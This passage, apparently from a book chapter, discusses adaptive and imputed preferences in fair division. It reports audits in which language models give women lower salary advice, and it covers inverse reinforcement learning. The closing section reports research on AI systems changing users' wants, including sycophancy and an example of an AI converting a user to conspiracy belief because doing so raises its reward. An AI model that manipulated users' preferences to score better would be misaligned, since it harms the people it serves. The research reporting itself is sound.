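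A question about an inheritance is closer to Ana's situation. A father leaves $1,000 to two sons who don't speak to each other. Reuben is convinced the estate is worth $1,200, and Simeon is convinced it is worth $800. Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked 62 people at lectures on justice, most of them trained in economics, how a family friend should divide it. 52% gave each son $500. The other 48% gave Reuben $600 and Simeon $400, so that each would think he had received half. This second division satisfies both sons equally, but Simeon gets less because he expects less, as Ana does. Nearly half the respondents found that acceptable, at least when the low expectation was a simple mistake about money.

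The price version has a similar difficulty. Smith may offer only 20 cents a pound because he doesn't care much for fruit. He may also have less to spend than Jones, since people in the same tax bracket can have very different savings and numbers of children to feed. Or he may have gone without fruit for so long that he no longer thinks of spending money on it. In that case, the 47% who gave Jones all the grapefruit were treating resignation as indifference. Equalising what the two would pay for their shares would have given Smith 8 grapefruit. Under that rule, resignation would raise his share, whereas Ana's cut hers, because she wants fewer units while Smith wants as many as ever but less strongly. A system would need to know which of these had happened before it could tell who was losing out.

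### What such questionnaires can show about justice

Yaari and Bar-Hillel think that we should test a theory of justice against people's moral judgements, much as we test other theories against evidence, although a good enough theory might eventually overrule some of those judgements. Their results are strong evidence that people don't think things should be divided on benefit figures alone. The gap between 82% and 28% is far too large to be chance, and students and professional economists gave similar answers in the more relaxed setting of a lecture.

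The difference between needs and tastes may not explain the whole gap. Doctors supplied the vitamin figures, while the prices reflected what Jones and Smith were willing to pay, so respondents may have trusted the vitamin figures more. The options in the vitamin version also listed how many milligrammes each person would get, which made equality easy to spot. The respondents were applicants taking an entrance examination, which may have encouraged them to look for a correct answer rather than consult their consciences. Most were native-born Israelis between 18 and 23, and Yaari and Bar-Hillel had no evidence that they would divide real fruit in the same way.

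Even a better questionnaire couldn't show that the majority is right. If everyone in a village, including the widows, thought that widows should eat less, a survey about sharing food would probably find wide support for giving them less. People's views about fair shares can adapt to injustice just as their wants can. The questionnaire is more useful for finding distinctions that a theory has missed than for deciding how much weight those distinctions deserve.

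### Language models dividing goods that people value differently

A language model can read both why people want something and how much they want it, so it could in principle treat needs and tastes differently. Researchers have mostly tested whether models divide things as people do when only tastes differ. In one problem that Hosseini and Khanna gave to four models from 2024, three people share three objects and 5 units of money. The first person values the objects at 45, 30 and 25, the second at 35, 40 and 25, and the third at 50, 5 and 45. If they take the first, second and third objects respectively, they have 45, 40 and 45, and giving the money to the second person brings all three to 45.

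In an earlier study, 55% of the people who answered this problem proposed that division. GPT-4o proposed it in 8 of 100 attempts, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2, and the other two models never did. The models missed it partly because they often handed out objects one at a time to whoever valued them most, and sometimes compared numbers wrongly. When given a menu of divisions, GPT-4o usually picked the equal one, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 picked it less than 2% of the time, so difficulty in finding it can't fully explain those two models' results.

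Newer models demand more when they are among the recipients. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told each participant that they were one of four pirates sharing ten objects, gave them a value for each object, and asked whether their share was acceptable or whether they would like to swap. After 150 people had answered ten questions each, the researchers put the same questions to several models. The models' answers matched those of individual people between 55% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most recent of the main group, matched them 61% of the time. Larger models matched people's answers no more often than small ones.

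The models were much less willing than people to accept their shares. People who could see what everyone else had received accepted 86% of the shares that were worth roughly a quarter of the treasure or more to the recipient, while GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 19%. Every model in the main group took more than 80% of the available swaps that would leave both sides at least as well off, while people took under half. But most models never gave up value to benefit another pirate, whereas a substantial fraction of people did.

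A model like this would be unlikely to accept too little on Ana's behalf. But if she was happy with a share, perhaps because she wanted Ben to have more, the model might still refuse it. Han and colleagues warn that such strictness could block agreements that would leave everyone better off, since a perfectly fair division of indivisible goods often doesn't exist. The pirates in their study differ only in what they value, and the researchers deliberately left out need and merit.

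### Need that people brought on themselves

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people who needed help with rent, medical bills or education. Lukk wrote the requests after studying 1.3 million real fundraising campaigns, and varied the cause of the hardship. In one set, five people can't pay the rent. One lost a job because of weak sales, another quit to look for better work, and a third was fired for missing shifts because of drinking. A fourth has the same drinking problem but has been sober for more than 30 days, and a fifth gives no cause.

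On average, the models gave $469 more to people whose hardship had an outside cause than to people who had caused their own. People who had caused it by an ordinary choice got $691 more than people who had caused it by something stigmatised, such as drinking. People described as trying to recover got $795 more. These differences are large, since an equal share among five people is $2,000. They are also much larger than the gaps between racial groups or between men and women, which averaged at most $121 even when Lukk disguised the comparison by varying the stories as well as the names.

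When the requests were identical except for names that suggested different races or genders, the typical model gave everybody the same amount every time. When only the cause of the hardship differed, it divided the money equally in 3% of cases. Lukk didn't ask people to divide the same money, but the pattern matches surveys of how the public in Western countries judges welfare claimants. He warns that a division isn't just merely because it agrees with those judgements, and is particularly concerned that models penalise people for stigmatised needs.

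The models' answers may reflect expected benefit as well as blame. Someone who is still drinking may lose the next job too, so a month's rent might do them less lasting good than it would someone who was laid off. Recovery could raise a person's share for the same reason. To separate the two factors, researchers would have to hold the expected benefit fixed.

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models which of two patients should get a kidney when the only relevant difference was that one used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs. They tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning. In an earlier survey, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without such a history, 3.2% gave it to the other, and the rest preferred to decide at random. The models mostly left the decision to chance, and chose the patient without such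 a history only 9.4% of the time with reasoning and 24.7% without it.

The models did this even though they held the other patient responsible. When asked whether patients were responsible for such behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 5, people averaged 4.42 and models 4.43. But the models thought it much more unfair to decide on that basis, rating the unfairness at 5.6 on a 7-point scale compared with 3.9 for people. Where models wrote out their reasoning, they usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility and then set it aside in favour of equal treatment. They also mostly chose at random when asked only who should get the kidney, so the question about fairness hadn't prompted that choice.

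An earlier study, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), seemed to find the opposite. It reported that models rarely chose to flip a coin between patients, even when they could. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the cases, since the two patients in their later study were otherwise identical. They got much the same results when they changed the wording to "flip a coin".

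The kidney results suggest that expected benefit may explain some of the gaps Lukk found. But the two tasks differ in other ways, since a model can give a drinker a few hundred dollars less and still help them, whereas someone refused a kidney may die. We can't infer from either result how a model would treat Louis, whose only hardship is that he can't afford claret.

The models' answers depended more than people's on whether the patient with the harmful habit had known the risks. Models without extended reasoning gave the kidney to the other patient 37.4% of the time when the patient had known, and 12.6% of the time when the patient had not known and could not easily have found out. People's answers hardly changed, so on this point the models were closer to Cohen than to the public.

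### Equal shares against a patient's benefit

Some patients need expensive treatment through no fault of their own. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, on 208 short cases about rare diseases. Each case offered two medically defensible actions, each favouring a different one of four principles: the patient's welfare, respect for the patient's own decisions, avoiding harm, and justice towards other patients. The models had to pick an action without explaining why.

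All 11 models chose justice more often than any other principle, picking it in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was available. Zhao and colleagues divided justice into four kinds: giving priority to the sickest, correcting unequal access, distributing resources equally, and doing the most good overall. Equal distribution made up the largest part of the models' choices, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that models put equal shares ahead of need.

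Under their definition, equal distribution depends on whether a very costly therapy, at $2 million a year for example, takes too much of a limited budget. A patient who needs such a therapy is like Arrow's haemophiliac, but the cost is greater. A model that refuses the therapy for the sake of equal shares treats an expensive need as many people would treat an expensive taste. Refusing could still be right, because the same money might save several other patients. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents also became less willing to equalise benefit when Smith absorbed very little from each fruit.

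But the cases don't show directly that models prefer equality to need, because the choices are between justice and other principles, such as the patient's welfare, rather than between kinds of justice. How often models chose each kind also depends on how often the cases offered it. GPT-4.1 wrote the cases, though people with medical or biomedical training reviewed them. Zhao and colleagues compared the models with one another rather than with doctors or patients.

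The GPT models' odds of choosing the action that respected the patient's own decisions were also 5.7 times as high when the case named an individual decision-maker as when it named a committee. Nearly all the cases involving justice included committees, so the models may have favoured justice partly because such committees divide budgets. A doctor who described the same patient without mentioning a committee might get different advice.

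Yaari and Bar-Hillel's method would test more directly whether models distinguish needs from tastes. A researcher could give a model the same figures twice, once as milligrammes of a vitamin and once as prices, and see whether the division changed. None of these studies made that comparison.

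## Language models that advise women to ask for less pay

The models that divided money and medicine in those studies were told what each person needed. People who ask for advice often don't say what they want, so a language model has to guess. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested what models guess when two job candidates differ only in gender. The models advised women to ask for less money than men and to care more about flexible hours and parental leave.

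### Two audits of advice on job negotiations

An audit of this kind sends a model many copies of the same request with one detail changed, then compares the answers. For their first audit, Born and colleagues sent 6,000 open-ended queries based on requests from experienced professionals who had used an AI negotiation coach on executive courses at two American universities. The user was a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant, was 35 or 45 years old, and explicitly said they were a man or a woman. Qualifications and circumstances stayed the same, and the requests deliberately gave little information so the model could fill in the rest. On average, the model advised men to seek $2,408 more than it advised women to seek, and the amount was higher for men in all six combinations of job and age.

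For the second audit, Born and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and sent 20,000 queries to each of four models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They again held qualifications, experience and occupation constant, but this time only first names and pronouns indicated the candidate's gender. On average, the models recommended salaries $5,820 higher for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude, so the average depends heavily on which models are included. They put more weight on the direction of the gap, which was the same for all four models.

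The models also advised men and women to negotiate for different things. In the first audit, standard items such as health and retirement benefits came up about equally often for both. But 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave were in advice to women, while 61% of the mentions of stock options or other equity were in advice to men. In the second audit, the models ranked 25 terms of employment by importance. Remote work and parental leave rose most for women, and equity and help with relocation rose most for men. The odds that a model would rank remote work highly were 2.32 times as great for women. If a model put remote work in the top half of the list for 50% of men, for example, it would do so for about 70% of women. The same comparison for equity gives about 38% of women.

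Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with the traditional role of a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more people linked a term with caregiving, the lower the models tended to rank it for men relative to women, with a correlation of −0.71. (A perfect match would be −1. With only 25 terms, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.86 and −0.45.)

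Neither audit measured what users did with the advice, so we don't know whether it lowers anybody's pay. It could, because people's expectations before a negotiation affect the outcome, and a difference in starting pay grows with every percentage raise. If a woman started on $5,820 less than a man and both got 3% more each year, she would have earned about $67,000 less after ten years. But she might ignore the advice, or the employer might refuse the man's higher figure.

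### Smaller gaps in 2024 and 2025

Earlier audits had found similar differences. For *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) sent 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT, asking what salary to propose first in a negotiation between a recent graduate and Google. When the prompt came from the graduate, every version suggested about $1,000, or 1%, more for those who gave their pronouns as he/him than for those who gave she/her. When it came from the employer, the difference was not significant for any version. The subject of the degree had a much larger effect. A history degree lowered the suggested salary by about $12,600 on average, compared with not mentioning a subject.

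Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked four models from different companies about jobs in Denver, varying the user's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. The suggested salaries differed significantly in 27.8% of the comparisons between two kinds of user, when chance alone would produce about 5%. These audits used different jobs, models and wording from the 2026 audits, so we can't tell from them whether the gap has grown.

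### Wants that the user never expressed

The modest salary targets in these audits are not adaptive preferences, at least not the user's. Ana really had come to want only 20 units, and the system read her wants correctly. The women in the audits had said nothing about wanting parental leave or a lower salary. The models apparently supplied these wants from what they had learned about women in general. Such a preference is imputed: the system assigns it to a person because it is typical of a group she belongs to. If anyone had adapted, it was other women, whose words and choices may have ended up in the training data. (Born and colleagues could not tell which stage of training was responsible.)

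An imputed preference can harm someone as much as an adaptive one. Suppose a newcomer who wants 60 units takes Ana's place in the common fund. Because women like Ana usually want 20, the system assumes that the newcomer does too. She gets 10 units instead of 25, although she has not adapted to anything. The system records her satisfaction as 0.5, but she has only a sixth of what she wants.

Correcting this error should be easier to justify than correcting Ana's adaptation. To give Ana more than she asks for, a designer has to set aside what she says about her own life, whereas the newcomer has not yet said anything the designer would need to overrule. But the newcomer may find the error harder to notice, because each piece of advice is sensible enough on its own and she never sees what the model would have told a man. If an employer paid men and women differently, someone could at least compare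 their contracts.

### Women who paid themselves less for the same work

Some women ask for less pay even without advice from a language model. *Gender Differences in Entitlement* (O'Brien, Major and Gilbert, 2012) describes two experiments that Major and two other colleagues published in 1984. In the first, students did clerical work for 20 minutes and then privately paid themselves what they thought was fair. Men took more than $3 on average, and women took less than $2. In the second, everyone received $4 in advance and did as much work as they thought was fair. The women worked longer, got more done and were more accurate than the men. Psychologists call this pattern depressed entitlement.

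Later experiments produced similar results. O'Brien and colleagues had 28 men and 51 women spend 20 minutes circling every letter "e" in a text about environmental regulations, then let them take a bonus of up to $5. The men took $3.79 on average and the women $2.73, although the women had completed more of the text and were just as accurate. At Yale, the psychologist John Jost asked 64 women and 68 men to write an essay about shopping for computers, and later asked what they would pay an author for it (Stanford GSB, 1998). The women named a figure 18% lower than the men's, but independent judges found the essays equally good.

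Caring less about money would not explain why the women did more work than men for the same $4. It also fits poorly with the finding, which O'Brien and colleagues cite, that women and men feel entitled to similar amounts when researchers lead them to expect the same pay. People tend to compare their pay with that of others of their own sex, so women who compare themselves with underpaid women will expect too little. Hogue and Yoder's *The Role of Status in Producing Depressed Entitlement* (2003) found, in an experiment with 180 undergraduates, that the gap in entitlement disappeared when the researchers raised the women's status.

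The experiments measured what people thought was fair, not what they wanted, so they don't establish that the women's preferences had adapted, though the pattern looks much like it. Baber could say that the women wanted the money as much as the men did and merely thought it wrong to take more. The experiments also don't show that the women's figure was the mistaken one. O'Brien and colleagues had some students unscramble sentences about merit, such as "Rich people deserve it", before saying what hourly pay they deserved. Men who did this gave an average of $11.47, compared with $8.61 among men who had unscrambled neutral sentences. The women's answers hardly differed between the two groups. The pay gap may therefore result more from men expecting too much than from women expecting too little.

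The gap between women's and men's pay expectations is also not universal. O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 students about the minimum pay they would accept for a future job and found no significant difference between men and women. Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2019) found no average difference between the wage demands of women and men in couples. It would therefore be wrong to assume that a particular woman asking for advice expects too little.

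### Respecting a preference or imposing one

The models' advice might still suit many of the women who receive it. Born and colleagues accept that women may on average care more than men about flexibility, and men more about pay. If so, ranking remote work higher for women is a reasonable guess. The correlation of −0.71 can't rule this out, because it relies on 500 people's ratings of which terms go with traditional roles, and stereotypes can be partly true.

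Born and colleagues reply that applying a group's average to someone who has said nothing about herself is discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They add that people's preferences depend on their workplaces and on the caring they expect to do, so a system that acts on past preferences may help preserve the conditions that produced them. A simpler reply is that the model can often ask people what they want instead of guessing. Suppose 60% of women and 45% of men would put flexibility before pay. A model that assumed women wanted flexibility and men wanted pay would be right about 60% of the women and 55% of the men.

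The average may also be out of date. Kray, Kennedy and Lee (2024) surveyed 1,435 MBA students and 1,939 alumni of a leading American business school and found that the women reported negotiating their salaries more often than the men, the opposite of what older studies had found. A model that learned from decades of articles about women not asking for more pay would be describing an earlier generation.

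Women's preferences explain the salary gap less well than they explain the rankings, because few people want less money for the same job. A woman might accept a lower salary in return for remote work, but the models recommended salaries in a separate task from the rankings and didn't present the lower figure as part of such a deal. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, a 2026 audit, also reports a gap when models act for the employer, and this gap can hardly come from giving women what they want. The models recommended paying women less than otherwise identical men, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar, even though they rated the women as better qualified.

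To find out whether models respect preferences or impose them, researchers would need to know what users want. They could ask men and women in these jobs to rank the same 25 terms, after telling them how much salary each term would cost. Born and colleagues cite evidence that men and women differ less over family-friendly terms when the long-term cost in pay is clear. If the models' rankings for men and women differed more than the rankings men and women gave themselves, the models would be exaggerating the difference. The researchers could then give a model each person's priorities and swap the names. If the model respected preferences, its advice would depend on the priorities and stay the same when the names changed.

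For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for financial advice, took the requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender, and added labels such as "I am a man" at random. GPT-5.2 advised men to put more of their savings into diversified share funds than women. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women had written, and this part remained when both had the same label. The other third came from the label alone. Only the part that came from people's writing could reflect respect for what they asked, since the label changed the advice even when the rest of the request was identical. But that part could also reflect low expectations that women had expressed in their requests.

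### Three remedies

A developer could hide the user's gender from the model. This would close the gap completely in the audits by Born and colleagues, because their queries differed only in gender. Real requests from men and women also differ in other ways. If salary advice resembles the investment advice that Choukhmane and colleagues studied, hiding gender would remove about a third of the gap.

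Hiding the user's gender may also be difficult. Sorokovikova and colleagues warn that an assistant with a memory of past conversations probably already has this information. Even if gender is hidden, a model may not treat the user as it treats a man. In the audit by Geiger and colleagues, GPT-4o advised graduates who gave no pronouns to ask for about $1,450 less than it advised men to ask for. It suggested slightly less for them than for women, though that difference narrowly missed the audit's strict test of significance.

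The model could instead ask users for their priorities. This is a good way to choose which terms to negotiate, since both women and men who want parental leave would get help with it. But the model may still make some guesses based on gender. When Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, changed only the word "man" to "woman" in prompts to 33 models, the models advised putting 1.8 percentage points less into share funds. Giving the models more information about the investor reduced this gap but didn't remove it. If the model also asks about pay, a woman who expects too little will name a low figure, and the model will repeat it if it defers to her.

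A third remedy is to give everyone the same market benchmark, such as the typical local salary for the job. Suppose the benchmark is $150,000. Tom expects to earn that much, but Maria has learned to expect $130,000. A model recommends a figure halfway between the benchmark and what the user seems to expect, then subtracts $6,000 if the user is a woman. The table shows the salary it would recommend that each of them ask for.

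| Remedy | Tom | Maria |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150,000 | $134,000 |
| Hide the user's gender | $150,000 | $140,000 |
| Ask what salary the user hopes for, and follow it | $150,000 | $130,000 |
| Give everyone the benchmark | $150,000 | $150,000 |

Hiding Maria's gender removes the $6,000 penalty but doesn't change her low expectation. Asking her what she hopes for doesn't change it either, and gives it more weight. Only the benchmark could change what she expects, and the experiments on self-payment suggest that it might, since women's sense of what they deserved rose to match men's when they expected equal pay.

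If most people in an occupation are women and employers have long underpaid them, a benchmark based on the market rate will pass on that underpayment. The market rate also can't determine how much someone should care about parental leave, so the model would still need to ask about priorities, and it could show what each option usually costs in salary when it asks.

Maria might see the benchmark and still ask for $130,000. The model would then have informed her without overriding her judgement. Whether it should also encourage her to want more is a harder question, which also arises with the films that researchers showed to poor farmers in Ethiopia. If she accepts $130,000 because she can't afford to lose the offer, a system that learns from her contract could wrongly infer that she didn't want more.

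## A learning system that mistakes few options for modest wants

Maria's contract would show the salary she accepted but not the alternatives she had. In economics, a person's choice set is the set of options they could actually choose from. A value learner that gets the choice set wrong can misread someone's wants even if it does everything else correctly. This mistake is especially likely with poor people, because they often have fewer options than an outsider would expect.

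### Five plain meals

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts choices between two options. For larger choice sets, value learners generally use an extended version. If r(c) is the reward for option c, the chance that a person chooses c is

P(c) = e^(β × r(c)) / Σ e^(β × r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set, and β again represents how reliably people choose what they prefer. With β at 1, each extra point of reward multiplies an option's weight by about 2.7. An option's chance is its weight divided by the total weight of everything on offer, so it depends on what else was there. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economics and machine learning arrived at this formula separately.

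Suppose a woman eats a plain meal because nothing else is available. A learner considers two hypotheses. If her wants are modest, she values a plain meal and a good meal at 1 each. If they are not, she values a plain meal at 1 and a good meal at 3. The learner initially gives each hypothesis a 50% chance.

If the learning system wrongly assumes that both meals were on offer, its model gives a woman with modest wants a 50% chance of choosing the plain one, and a woman who prefers good meals a 12% chance. One plain meal therefore raises the probability that she has modest wants from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.12), or about 81%. Each further plain meal multiplies the odds by about 4.2, so after five meals the probability is over 99.9%. If the model correctly includes only one meal, she is certain to eat it under either hypothesis, and the probability stays at 50% however often she eats.

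| What the learner assumes about the good meal | After one plain meal | After five |
|---|---|---|
| It was on offer every time | 81% | over 99.9% |
| It was never on offer | 50% | 50% |
| Equal chances that it was always or never on offer | 57% | 51% |

The last row shows that a little doubt has a large effect. Even a woman who didn't care which meal she got would be unlikely to pick the plain one five times running, so the learner raises the probability that there was no good meal. But this works only because neither hypothesis includes a preference for plain food. Someone who preferred it might well choose it five times in a row, and the learner would struggle to distinguish her from someone with no choice.

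Economists face the same problem in data on purchases. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) notes that a choice from a single option reveals nothing about preferences, yet researchers usually assume that everyone could choose from the same known set. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) adds that people's circumstances, such as a shortage of cash, may affect both the hidden limits on their options and their preferences. Ignoring these limits can cause large errors. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimates what share of a market each of five brands would have if everyone considered all five. In one market, allowing for choice sets that the researchers can't see lowers a brand's estimated share from 29% to 10%, moving it from first place to fourth.

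The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, which inferred what travellers want from a route using 110 million trips and improved its recommendations by 16% to 24%. It avoids much of this difficulty because a map shows which roads a driver could have taken, although not whether the driver could afford the toll.

### A robot that learned the opposite of the truth

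*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) simulates what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's choice set. A simulated person shows the robot the best route in their choice set across a grid of 400 squares, some covered in lava. The robot uses the formula above to infer how much the person minds lava and long journeys, then plans its own route.

Freedman and colleagues measured how many points the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real choice set. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points. A negative loss means the mistake happened to help. The table shows the average loss for each kind of error. "Best route" means the best one in either the person's real choice set or the one the robot assumed.

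| Could the person take the best route? | Options the robot assumed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The losses of 0.04 and −0.04 cancel out, and Freedman and colleagues prove that they must. Suppose the person would make the same choice from a small choice set as from a large one. If the robot assumes the small set when the large one is correct, it may lose some points. If we swap the sets, we also swap the robot's behaviour and the behaviour we compare it with, so the loss becomes an equal gain. When both mistakes are equally likely, the average loss is zero.

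Poor people can't count on this, because poverty often removes the options they would have liked best, and they would therefore choose differently from the larger set. A designer with plenty of options will also probably overestimate other people's options more often than underestimate them. The robot can detect only the underestimates, which are exposed when somebody does something it had assumed was impossible. Somebody with fewer options than it assumed will never expose the error in this way.

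The worst results came when the robot assumed people had good options that they lacked and overlooked bad options that they had. In one example, the person could choose only between two terrible routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot concluded that the person liked lava and long journeys.

Suppose a hungry woman can have a plain meal or nothing, and takes the meal. A learning system wrongly assumes she chose from a plain meal, a good meal and a feast. It considers two possibilities, that she values these at 1, 2 and 3 respectively or at 3, 2 and 1. After observing this one choice, it assigns an 88% probability to the second, which means she prefers worse food.

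Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. That would help here, since adding "no meal" to the learner's list, at the bottom of one scale and the top of the other, would lower its confidence from 88% to 73%. But it would not help the woman whose only option was a plain meal, because the original mistake was to assume she had options she didn't have.

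Freedman and colleagues presented this early work at a workshop. No real people took part, and the choice sets were mostly random. The typical loss was zero for every kind of error, and about half of the total behind the 2.06 came from one of the 24 trials. The simulations show that a robot can learn the opposite of the truth, but they don't show how often this would happen.

### Repairs since 2020

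*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that a very small error in how a system models people's behaviour can produce a large error in the rewards it infers. In the paper's experiments, however, the inferred rewards consistently improved as the model of behaviour did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a result by Skalse and Abate that the standard formula tolerates a fairly wide range of errors, whereas a model that assumes people always choose the best option tolerates none.

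Other researchers have tried to infer people's limits along with their wants. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a method that separates constraints shared by everyone from preferences that differ between people, and applies the choice formula only to feasible options. It looks for constraints among the things that nobody in the data does. This would work for a village where no one can get a good meal. But if the richer villagers ate well, the method could not treat good meals as out of reach for the poorer ones, and would have to attribute their plain meals to taste.

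Some people have options they don't know about. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), two simulated people want a robot to reach the same goal, but only one believes the robot can move through walls. The paper's method infers the shared goal from either person's choices. It could in principle also infer what a woman wants when she passes a canteen every day because she wrongly thinks it is closed to her. People may also still be learning how to get what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that a system can reliably infer such a person's preferences under some conditions, and that no such guarantee is possible under others.

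A system could also show people what it has inferred. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (*From Weights to Words*, 2026) built a method that describes a person's apparent preferences in plain language and lets the person edit them. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people in each, the edits made the system better at predicting choices it hadn't seen. If a system told the woman that she seemed to like plain food, she could reply that no other food was available. This takes less work than reconstructing the options everyone had, but it relies on people feeling free to complain, and the widows at Singur may not have felt free to.

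### When her wants really are modest

These repairs suit cases like Jayamma's, where, as Baber argued, a person accepts little because nobody has offered more.

Now suppose someone does offer the woman a good meal alongside the plain one every day, and over ten days she takes each five times. The probability the system assigns to modest wants rises from 50% to about 99%. This conclusion is correct, because years of plain meals have left her with no preference for anything better. More data would only raise the probability further, and the system's choice set needs no correction because it already includes both meals.

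We would still have to decide what she is owed, because better inference can only help us work out whether we are dealing with Jayamma or with Ana. A system that shares out food to satisfy preferences equally would have no reason to give her the good meals, but a doctor who knew she was malnourished would.

### Satisfaction rises while the shares stay the same

So far Ana's wants have shrunk only once, before she encountered the AI. But the system divides the fund repeatedly, and people may adapt to what it gives them. Suppose that every year each person's demand moves a fraction k of the way towards the share they received. Someone who wants d units and receives x will want d + k(x − d) the following year.

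Under the equal-satisfaction rule, everyone receives the same proportion s of what they want, so x = s × d. Next year's demand is therefore

d × (1 − k + k × s).

The number in brackets is the same for Ana, Ben and Clara, so their demands shrink by the same factor and stay in the ratio 1 to 3 to 6. Each person's share is proportional to their demand, so the shares stay at 10, 30 and 60 forever.

Satisfaction doesn't stay the same. The three people start out wanting 200 units in total, 100 more than the fund contains, and this excess shrinks by the fraction k each year. After t years it is 100 × (1 − k)^t, so everyone's satisfaction is

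s = 1 / (1 + (1 − k)^t),

which starts at 0.5 and climbs towards 1. The table uses k = 0.2.

| Year | Ana wants | Ben wants | Clara wants | Shares | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 | 120 | 10, 30, 60 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 13 | 40 | 80 | 10, 30, 60 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 11 | 33 | 66 | 10, 30, 60 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 61 | 10, 30, 60 | 0.99 |

After twenty years, the system would record everyone as equal and almost perfectly satisfied, although nobody had received any extra units. The shares would still depend on what people happened to want when the system started. If it had started while Ana still wanted 60 units, she would have received 25 every year instead of 10.

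This result assumes that the fund stays the same size, that nobody's wants respond to what the others get, that wants have no minimum level and, most importantly, that everyone adapts at the same rate. If only Ana adapts, at 20% a year, her demand falls while Ben's and Clara's stay at 60 and 120. Her share drops from 10 units to fewer than 4 after ten years and continues towards zero, while the system records all three as equally satisfied throughout. More generally, people who adapt faster lose share to people who adapt more slowly, so the rule gives people an incentive to stay discontented.

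Real wants probably don't fall this smoothly. The slum families waiting for a house had mostly not become content with cardboard walls, and the German data suggested that people adapt little to poverty. If wants had a minimum, such as the food someone needs to stay alive, satisfaction would stop short of 1 and Ana's share would eventually stop falling. The example shows that rising satisfaction doesn't by itself prove that a system is treating people better.

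### Conversations that change what people want

In that example, the AI affects people's wants only through what it gives them. An AI that talks to people can also affect their wants directly, and several experiments in 2026 tested how much.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any values. Others read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. Immediately afterwards, those who had talked to an AI gave somewhat more weight to personal interests, such as success, relative to concern for others. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale and had almost vanished by the next task.

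Preferences about whom to talk to moved further. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them one or the other to talk to for five minutes. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. This effect held even for people who had originally wanted a human. In a separate study of 981 people over 28 days, daily conversations with ChatGPT also shifted preferences away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

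Some of this may be learning, which Elster would not count as adaptation. People found the AI more supportive than they had expected, and those who had asked for a human and got one found their partner less supportive than they had expected. But people can learn little about what a friend could offer from five minutes with a stranger.

AI can also make people harder to satisfy. In Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people discussed personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks. Those whose AI consistently agreed with them were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives afterward than those whose AI stayed neutral (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent about as much time with other people. They seem to have acquired something like an expensive taste, since similar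 time with other people satisfied them less, but unlike Louis they hadn't set out to acquire it. When another group tried three styles of AI, 55% chose to continue with the agreeable one, so a system that learned from their choices would have supplied more agreement.

These effects are mostly small or brief, and none of the experiments tested whether an AI can lower the wants of people who have little. Developers could still unintentionally reward a system for doing so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the AI loses 100 points for showing him the first one. But it turns him into a believer, and the AI gains 100 points for each one after that. If the AI plans at least three steps ahead and scores each step by Bob's preferences at the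 time, it will convert him. Similarly, the system that runs Ana's fund could raise everyone's satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.71 by persuading Clara to want 60 units instead of 120. It could raise everyone's satisfaction to 1 by persuading all three to halve their wants.

### Which version of a person should count?

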